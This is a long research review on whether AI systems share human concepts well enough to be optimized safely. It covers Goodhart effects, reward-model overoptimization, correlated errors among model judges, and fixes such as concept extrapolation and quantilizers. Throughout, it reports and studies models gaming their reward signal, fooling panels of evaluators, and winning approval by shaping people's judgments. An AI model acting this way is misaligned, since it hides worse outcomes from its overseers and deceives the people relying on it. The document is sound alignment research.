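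Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the scores of genuine instances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. False positives are still one outcome in 1,000, and their scores are normally distributed with the same average but a standard deviation of 2, because the concept is less reliable about unfamiliar things. Among outcomes that score above 3, about 5% are false positives. Above 4 the share is 42%, and above 5 it is 96%. An AI would have to look at about 150,000 outcomes, on average, to find one above 5. So search can find false positives even when the concept doesn't score them higher on average, as long as their scores vary more.

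*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that an AI maximizing a measure can produce infinitely bad results on the true goal, even when the two are closely correlated. The paper treats the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and the result can hold even if the discrepancy averages zero and has a tiny variance at every level of the goal. For example, if the discrepancy's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.995. In the proof, the discrepancy has a heavier tail for worse outcomes, meaning that very large errors are less rare, so the highest scores come increasingly from terrible outcomes.

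This is a worst case built for the proof, so we can't infer from it what to expect from a real concept. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier work found that the outcome depends on how thick the discrepancy's tail is compared with the goal's. We learn very little about either tail by testing ordinary cases.

### Extremal Goodhart and edge instantiation

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk, so height no longer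 predicts basketball ability at that extreme.

Only extremal Goodhart matches the calculation above, because regressional Goodhart makes optimization disappointing but not harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a score that is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected true value of an outcome with score $s$ is

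$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variances are equal, the true value rises on average by half as much as the score. The outcome is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better outcome on average. Simple noise of this kind therefore can't explain cases where the true value falls as the score rises.

Yudkowsky (2016) conjectured in *Edge instantiation* that for most objectives people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring outcome is at an extreme edge of the possible solutions, where it would look to us like a very unnatural instance of what we wanted, or not an instance at all. He also thought the problem would be hard to patch. Suppose an AI's objective is to have as many trees as possible in a valley. A mature oak needs many square metres and a seedling only a few square centimetres, so the highest-scoring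 valley is packed with seedlings. If developers add a minimum height, the highest-scoring valley might be full of steel masts with plastic needles.

The masts also suggest why false positives might often get high scores. A real pine needs water, light and protection from beetles. A mast needs none of these, so more masts can stand in the valley and none will die. In general, a false positive only has to meet the requirements included in the AI's concept, while a genuine instance has to meet others too. But false positives don't always have the advantage. Steel masts cost far more than acorns, so an AI with a small budget would plant oaks even if its concept of a tree were badly wrong.

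### Overoptimized reward models

Researchers have measured this effect with reward models, networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people will like a new answer. Developers can train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, or have it write $n$ answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-$n$.

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in their place and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. When the researchers optimized answers for a smaller model's score, the true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-$n$ it followed the formula

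$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting point when $d$ is twice as large. If it peaked at the best of 32 answers, for example, the whole gain would be gone at the best of about 60,000, which was the largest search in the study.

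Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart causes most of the decline. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping. All the reward models in the experiment used GPT-3's architecture, so they probably represented text in fairly similar ways. If so, the similarity didn't keep the true score from falling.

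Later theory supports the general shape of these curves. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, as best-of-$n$ optimization increases, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The proof doesn't give the turning point for a particular reward model.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much additional data helps. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model providing the true scores. They trained smaller models on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by the large model, then used them to search through up to 8,192 answers. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest average true score at any number of answers searched, $n$, as if developers had known exactly when to stop. This peak grew roughly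 with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, $M$.

They also derived this pattern in a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on how far optimization may move the chatbot from its usual answers, measured by KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons ($pM$) to a million raises the part of the limit set by the data by only 38%. More search doesn't help for long either. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is about $\log n-1$, so once $n$ is several times the number of relevant comparisons, the limit stops rising.

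The experiment can't establish the exact formula, because a plain logarithm fitted the main results almost as well (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992). But both formulas imply slow progress, and the square root of $M$, which would imply much faster progress, fitted far worse (an $R^2$ of 0.803). Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences for future work.

### Errors that models share

If different models made unrelated mistakes, developers could catch false positives by comparing several models' judgments. For example, if five models each had an independent 10% chance of accepting a particular false positive, all five would accept it once in 100,000 times. This check becomes less useful as the models' mistakes become more alike.

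*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order or sample of their training data. The models were about equally accurate on familiar examples. Some had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. On two tasks, writing summaries and giving helpful answers, two such models ranked different answers first out of the same sixteen more than half the time. Some of those answers may have been nearly tied.

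Averaging five such models helped. On the summary task, the answers chosen this way beat the original system's 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for a single reward model. But averaging didn't solve the problem, because the models shared some mistakes. When a chatbot was trained on the average helpfulness score, about half of its answers became lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. On the summary task, the answers doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimization can move answers into regions where every reward model extrapolates wrongly in the same direction.

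*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with language models as evaluators. A model practised school mathematics problems, and several models judged its solutions without an answer key. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising, apparently because the model had found strategies that raised its scores from all of them.

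Image classifiers provide an older example of shared mistakes. An adversarial example is a photograph with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network misclassify it. Researchers have known since 2013 that these examples often transfer, meaning that a photograph altered to fool one network also fools others with a different architecture or different training photographs. A 2019 experiment suggests why. Researchers altered photographs so that a network would misclassify them, for example by taking a dog for a cat, and labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these photographs, which looked mislabelled to people, still classified ordinary photographs fairly well.

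The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Different networks learn these patterns but people don't use them, so the mismatch with human concepts would be hard to notice by comparing networks with one another. An AI rewarded for producing pictures of cats could add these patterns to any picture, and other networks might well classify it as a cat. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, though, and we can't assume that the concepts of large language models are equally easy to exploit.

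*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors directly by comparing 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar internal representations may explain this, citing vec2vec's translation of embeddings.

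*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on them.

These comparisons probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong options tempt people as well as models, so we should expect models to share more errors than random choice would produce. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two good models that give the same "wrong" answer may both be right. These cases will make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Still, the trend counts against using a panel of capable models as an independent check on one another's concepts. If the models have converged, their agreement about an unusual case is weaker evidence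 that people would agree too.

### The same principles in hard cases

Developers already write something like objectives in human concepts. Several companies publish or use specifications, which tell a model in ordinary language how to behave, for example to be factual or to assume good intentions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which models apply such principles differently.

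Researchers started from a list of 3,307 values and generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting claiming that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered every request. A language model then scored each answer from 0 (extremely opposed to a value) to 6 (extremely in favour). In more than 70,000 cases, the scores differed widely across most of the models.

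That figure is weak evidence about shared concepts, because the companies give their models different principles. The five OpenAI models are a better test, since OpenAI trains all of them to follow one published specification. In a random sample of requests, all five complied with it 76% of the time, according to a majority vote of three evaluators: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was one of the five. On requests where the five had disagreed strongly, all of them complied only 18% of the time. All five failed on 5.1% of these requests, compared with 1.1% of the random sample, which suggests that some principles contradict each other, so no answer could have satisfied them all.

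The evaluators' disagreements are the clearest evidence of different interpretations. All three were given the full specification and judged the same answers, but any two agreed only 68–77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied with the specification, because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it didn't, because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate.

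Both evaluators surely know what "factual" means in ordinary cases, but they disagreed about whether a deliberate omission counts, and the specification doesn't cover this. Zhang and colleagues checked the disputed cases and attribute most of them to such differences in interpretation, not to oversights. *Mind the Gap* (2026) concludes that annotators and training algorithms have to settle what the principles leave open, which gives them considerable discretion.

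The percentages don't measure how often models disagree in normal use, because the researchers chose requests on which models were likely to disagree. But an AI that optimizes an objective is also selective, because it favors outputs that score well. If parents rate a curriculum higher when it omits inconvenient theories, an AI whose concept of "factual" permits omissions will tend to produce such curricula.

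### Whether disagreement shrinks with capability

An optimist can reply that these problems come from imperfect concepts, and that concepts improve as models become more capable. Current language models can explain why a phone mast isn't a tree, which a weak image classifier couldn't do. If the remaining disagreements keep shrinking, perhaps there will eventually be none left for optimization to exploit.

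For this to work, the disagreements have to shrink fast enough. Let $q$ be the share of outcomes that are false positives with top scores. The chance that the highest-scoring of $N$ outcomes is a false positive is about $qN$ when $qN$ is small. To keep that chance below 1%, an AI that considers a million outcomes needs $q$ to be below one in 100 million. If a more capable successor considers ten times as many outcomes, its $q$ has to be ten times smaller to keep the risk the same. A lower overall error rate would not be enough if the remaining errors had the highest scores.

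To test the reply, researchers could have increasingly capable models search for the outcomes that best fit a concept, with the more capable models searching more. People who knew all the relevant facts would then judge whether the outcomes each model selected really fit the concept. The optimist would be right if the share of false positives fell from one model to the next. No published study seems to have done this with human judges and today's most capable systems.

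The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$, which governs the decline in the true score, became smaller as reward models grew. This is the best support for the optimist, but the true score came from another reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues compared how reward models rated the answers they scored highest with how separately pretrained reward models rated the same answers. The gap remained at model sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

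It would also help to know whether comparing models' answers still reveals their mistakes. Kim and colleagues counted only questions on which both models were wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead counts every pair of answers in which at least one is wrong, and calculates how often both are wrong in the same way. Comparing answers can't reveal those shared mistakes. If the share of such pairs fell as models improved, a panel of newer models would be a better check than a panel of older ones.

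Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that capability makes the problem worse. They consider an AI that knows its environment and perfectly optimizes a fixed objective $\hat r$ that ranks outcomes, when people's real preferences are $r^*$. Under their assumptions, the result is catastrophic unless the objective contains a minimum amount of information about those preferences:

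$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\epsilon}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the lowest value that people would consider safe, and $\epsilon$ is roughly the value they would get from an AI that optimized an unrelated objective. $p$ is the probability that a capable AI could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face. If $v$ is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the term in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is also one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so developers would need more than two billion choices.

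The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the AI can't infer anything about one forest from learning that a similar forest is good. A believer in shared concepts would reject this assumption. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form known groups whose members all have the same value, and $p$ becomes the probability of reaching a group. They expect this to make little difference because they think similar outcomes are about equally attainable. That may hold for narrow groups. But if the AI's concept correctly grouped all the valleys with healthy forests, the AI could probably reach one of them in most circumstances. With $p$ at 0.5, the minimum is only about 5 bits. So the theorem doesn't refute the believer in shared concepts, who can say that good concepts supply these groups, but it does show how much those concepts would have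 to get right.

### Values and physical things

Even a very capable AI may find it harder to correct mistakes about terms like "fair" and "harmful" than about terms like "tree". A mistake about trees tends to produce wrong predictions. An AI that took masts for living pines would expect them to grow, and would discover its mistake when they didn't. A mistake about fairness may produce wrong predictions only about what people will say, and an AI that learns from people's judgments also learns their mistakes.

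Optimization adds a second difference, because an AI can satisfy some concepts by changing people's judgments. Persuading people that a mast is alive doesn't make it alive. But if an AI's concept of a fair policy is close to "a policy that people judge to be fair", persuading them is one way to satisfy it, and sometimes the easiest. The highest-scoring false positives would then be the unfair policies that people are least able to recognise as unfair.

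There is also a good case for stating objectives in terms of values rather than physical things. Physical terms are easy to satisfy in ways nobody wants, as the valley full of seedlings shows. The seedlings are young trees, so the AI's concept of a tree could match ours perfectly and the outcome would still be bad. "A valley that is good for the people who live there" excludes the seedlings even if nobody thought of them in advance. Language models have also been trained on many arguments about hard cases of fairness and harm, and probably far fewer about unusual trees. And when people disagree about a case, a model that sides with some of them isn't necessarily mistaken.

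The stress tests can't show whether values are harder to share than physical concepts, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately set values against one another and ran no comparable test on physical terms. Researchers could ask the same twelve models whether borderline objects count as trees, bridges or injuries, and whether borderline actions count as fair, honest or harmful. The cases in both groups would need to divide people about equally. If the models disagreed much more about the actions, and about which facts were relevant to them, that would support the view that values are harder to share. If they disagreed by a similar amount in both groups, the difficulty would lie in edge cases generally.

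## Whether an objective needs exactly shared concepts

The sceptical case assumes an AI that ranks outcomes by its own version of a human concept and searches for the highest-ranking one. With a different design, the AI's version may not have to match the human one so closely. The objective could refer to a human concept without defining it, the AI could ask people about doubtful cases, or it could search less hard. Some people also argue that language models already interpret instructions well enough that much of the worry is out of date.

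### Deferring to what people mean

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concepts of the two trees were much the same. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because he meant what other English speakers who can tell the trees apart mean by the word. Putnam argued that what a word like "elm" refers to depends partly on the speaker's links to other people and to actual trees.

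An AI might defer in the same way. Its objective could be to avoid what people mean by "harm", without defining the word. Fodor and Lepore's objection that similar concepts can cover different cases would then matter less, because the AI would treat its own concept of harm as a guess about ours and correct it.

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes Arbital's version of this idea, which is that a rule for working out human values from evidence could plausibly be much shorter than a description of the values. Arbital added that, as of 2017, no formal proposal for such a rule had survived criticism.

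Even a short rule contains terms that the AI has to interpret correctly. It must know whose usage counts, extend that usage to cases nobody has considered, and distinguish what people mean from what they say. For example, if a clinic hides a drug's side effects, a patient may report that the drug did her no harm. The side effects are still harm in her sense of the word, although she doesn't know about them. An AI that avoided only what people call harm could satisfy its objective by hiding side effects too.

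This is the binding problem again, with "what people mean by harm" in place of "harm". Training examples in which people's reports are accurate fit both the intended objective and the one about what people say, as with the vault's two reporters. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training that is ambiguous between two substantially different goals may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one in new situations. The result doesn't establish how often this will happen.

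Barnett also quotes an earlier form of the problem from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bensinger argued that programmers can't simply tell a young AI to become friendly once it is smart enough to know what that means. They would have to write the instruction in code, and the AI would follow the code regardless of what they meant. Language models weaken this objection because they can read the instruction in English, but developers still have to make the model act on the instruction's meaning.

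Deference also works better for elms than for harm. A botanist can settle a dispute about an elm by examining the tree. But when a doctor withholds an optional treatment, people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the patient was harmed, so an AI that defers to them needs another rule for deciding what to do. If the AI can influence how people use the word "harm", it may also find changing their usage easier than preventing harm. Developers could remove that incentive by fixing the word's meaning as of a set date, but the AI would then ignore anything people learned about harm afterwards.

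Deference weakens the content premise, because the AI's own concept of harm can start out quite poor. The AI's concepts still need to match ours well in a few other cases, such as "person", "sincere" and "mistaken". Convergence on photographs of everyday objects is weak evidence that these concepts match. Some of them may also be the kind of reflective concept on which Yudkowsky expects minds to differ most.

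### Asking where candidate concepts disagree

Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Medicine then made it possible for a heart to stop without the other two following. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that still uses the old definition and would therefore arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths. They call the separation of these features model splintering. Their remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Unlike utility rebinding, concept extrapolation may be necessary even if the AI's description of the world stays the same, because the world itself can change.

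One way to prepare for splintering is to keep several concepts that fit the data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can label them perfectly by using either the animal or the background. Ordinary training usually yields only one of these rules, often the simpler one, and gives no sign that the other also fits the data.

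Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several output heads, each of which gives its own answer. Every head has to label the training photographs correctly. The method also uses a second, unlabelled collection, which might include cows in a desert, and makes the heads' answers there as independent as possible. Leaving out an optional term, the training minimizes

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)$$

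where $L(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled photographs, $I$ is the information that two heads' answers share on the unlabelled ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still rely on the same features.

A person then labels the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the program keeps the most accurate head. In tests where a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four extra labels outperformed two other methods that used 128.

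Choosing the questions well matters even more when disagreements are rare. If "living pine" and "pine-shaped object" differ on one photograph in 1,000, sixteen random labels have only a 1.6% chance of including such a case. Sorting a collection of 10,000 photographs by disagreement would put the roughly ten such cases at the top. But DivDis might not produce these two candidates, because its training favours heads whose answers are independent, and theirs would be almost identical across the collection. Developers would need a collection with many unusual trees, so they would already have to know roughly what kind of photograph separates the two candidates.

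In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried concept extrapolation on an agent playing the video game of the same name. The agent got a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. Their algorithm examined 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals. A person looked at a picture illustrating each goal and chose the coin.

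| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal the person chose | 71.7% |

One human choice made a clear difference, although the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds its candidates. The averaging agent did fairly well without any human input, but that depended on the game, where an agent can often collect the coin while moving right. Averaging wouldn't help a surgeon with two concepts of consent, one of which permits an operation that the other forbids.

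Anyone who relies on such questions also has to answer them correctly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which proposes a different training method, assumes that developers can train the AI in situations where the intended goal and its rival call for different behavior, and that they have a reliable reward in those situations. Both assumptions apply here as well. The paper notes that the second may fail in practice, because rewards can be wrong in such corner cases. People might label a perfect steel pine as a living tree, and the program would then keep the wrong head.

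The AI doesn't ask at all if every candidate makes the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a version of this for panels of AI judges. Suppose $J$ judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

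If five judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 60% of a single judge's variance, whereas two independent judges would reduce it to 50%. Adding more judges with this correlation can never bring it below 50%.

The scores alone also can't be used to detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges each give 9 out of 10 to a science curriculum that omits evolution. The curriculum may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and each judge overrates it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the panel. If that evidence is one more judge's score, an error by the new judge can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside checks whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge.

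DivDis has some advantage over an ordinary panel because it trains its heads to differ. But all the heads use features from the same network. If that network has no feature that separates living trees from steel ones, every head will accept the mast. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, so a panel of separate models may also raise fewer questions over time.

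Querying weakens the content premise, because only one of the candidate concepts has to be right. It still requires some convergence between the AI's concepts and people's, but it can work less well if the candidates converge too much with each other. If they all agreed, the AI would never ask, even if they were all wrong.

### Choosing from the top few per cent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard an AI optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is a quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one.

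A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution $D$, such as the actions people take when they do the same job. It ranks these actions by its objective and samples from the top share $q$, keeping their relative frequencies. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the resulting bound. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer chooses action $a$, then

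$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

This holds because restricting the choice to the top share $q$ multiplies the probability of each action there by at most $1/q$, while every other action gets a probability of zero. The same bound applies to a group of actions. If false positives make up 0.1% of the base distribution and the quantilizer samples from the top 1%, the chance that it picks one is at most

$$\frac{0.001}{0.01}=10\%$$

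That is the worst case, in which every false positive scores in the top 1%. To calculate it, we only need to know how common false positives are in the base distribution, not how the AI's concept scores them. Taking the best of 100 draws has about the same worst-case risk, 9.5%, so much of the protection comes from searching less.

The drawback is a lower score. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million draws averages about 4.9.

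A 10% risk per choice may also be far too high. Over 20 independent choices, the chance of at least one false positive could reach 88%. To keep that chance near 10%, the quantilizer would have to sample from the top 20% each time, so it would behave much more like the people it learned from.

The bound also covers the size of the damage. If the things the objective leaves out can only make an outcome worse, and the base distribution's average loss from them is $k$, then the quantilizer's average loss from them is at most $k/q$. Carey explains that no other strategy offers a better guarantee in this setting. The guarantee fails if the omitted things can also make an outcome better without limit. Rare disasters and rare large gains could then cancel out in the base distribution's average, while the quantilizer might select only the disasters.

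Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games. In each one, an AI that fully optimized the stated score got a high score but performed badly at the real task. For example, a car that earned points for moving to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. Quantilizers beat these optimizers every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation of people in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two.

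The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human behaviour as a base. Teachers may forget to mention some failures when they specify an objective, but they are unlikely to forget the ones they often commit themselves. For example, foresters might never think to prohibit planting steel masts, but they hardly ever plant any, so a base drawn from their behaviour would rarely include that failure.

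In practice the base would probably be a network that imitates people, which leaves a gap in the safeguard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied a similar safeguard for chatbots, in which developers penalize a chatbot during training for moving too far from a base model, as measured by KL divergence. Even an ideal imitator must give some probability to actions that the people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out, especially in new situations. The chatbot can then favour those actions while staying close to the imitator.

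Cohen and colleagues proved that, after a simple, unprecedented event, an agent may be able to get nearly the maximum reward while staying close to such an imitator. The amount of training data hardly changes this. They also trained a language model in this way and found that it exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

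The same gap would affect a quantilizer. Suppose people in an unfamiliar situation would choose false positives 0.1% of the time, but the imitator gives them a probability of 1%. The bound on the quantilizer's chance of choosing a false positive then rises from 10% to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would close the gap in theory. Nobody can compute that imitator exactly, and they had no way to test an approximation.

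Softer selection is easier to use. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method that samples $n$ answers and selects one, with a setting that ranges from choosing uniformly at random to always taking the highest-scoring answer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions per choice. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some settings raised this by about 8–9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead leaves the search unchanged and lowers the scores of responses about which the reward model is uncertain. This should help with unfamiliar false positives, but not with those that the reward model scores highly with little uncertainty.

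Quantilizers weaken the optimization premise more than any other reply. They work only if the AI's concept is good enough that its top-ranked actions are better on average, and if false positives are rare in the base distribution. Both conditions concern agreement about ordinary cases, for which the evidence of convergence is strongest. But people most want a powerful AI's help with things they can't yet do, and quantilizers offer the least help there because a base distribution of human actions contains few good plans for such things.

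### Language models that already follow instructions

Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had made a large part of the problem easier. Earlier writers on AI risk often imagined a system that took its instructions too literally. Yudkowsky described a genie that gets your mother out of a burning building by throwing her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its only goal is to fill a cauldron. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people intend, and he didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like the broom's.

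Barnett separated three things that people often confuse: an AI's understanding of human values, a specification of those values that people can use, and an AI that cares about them. Understanding isn't enough for a specification, because an AI that knows what we value might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 answers moral questions openly, and Barnett thought its accuracy was approaching an average person's. He suggested that people could soon ask a later model about any outcome and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

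MIRI's researchers answered that getting an AI to care had always been the hard part. Soares has written that most of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at any goal at all. Barnett agreed that they had always considered this difficult, but quoted earlier passages in which they also expected specification to be hard. In one, from 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early. So Barnett seems right that the evidence should have changed some minds about specification.

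A second reply is that a model may judge the outcomes people normally ask about as well as an average person does, and still misjudge the outcomes that a powerful search would find. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgment, and notes that Yudkowsky's genie only had to respect the judgments you would make yourself. That standard is fair for a specification that people consult, but it is a weaker defence of one that an AI maximizes, because an average person can also be fooled, and a powerful search would look for outcomes that fool them.

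A language model used as a value function is acting as a reward model, so we should expect some of the same overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports that accuracy declined late in training with a panel of evaluators. The same thing happened when a model was the only evaluator of its own answers, although in both cases the evaluations were good enough to help at first.

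A year later, Barnett restated his point in a way that partly avoids this reply. He wrote that people around 2015 expected an AI to pursue a fixed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. His argument depends on whether powerful AIs will continue to work like this. If they do, there may be no fixed function for them to exploit. Mistakes have less chance to build up in an assistant that interprets each request afresh than in a system that spends months maximizing a score, but developers already use scores to train these assistants.

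Recent evidence partly supports each side. In Zhang and colleagues' stress tests, OpenAI's models all complied with the company's specification on most randomly sampled requests, even though every request set two values against each other. This supports Barnett, but the evaluators' disagreements about what the specification required count against him. The robot experiments are also mixed. Selecting actions by imperfect learned scores made the robots safer overall, but as the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose scores were too optimistic.

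Barnett's argument supports the human match and content premises for ordinary cases. It also supports part of the binding premise, because developers can state a request in plain English without first finding a concept in the network's weights. The argument requires little convergence, since one model whose answers match people's would be enough, even if its internal representations were unlike those of any person or other model. For instance, Qwen2-VL's judgments of how similar objects are matched people's much more closely than its internal activity would suggest. But internal similarity matters if developers want to check whether the concept behind a model's answers also guides its actions.
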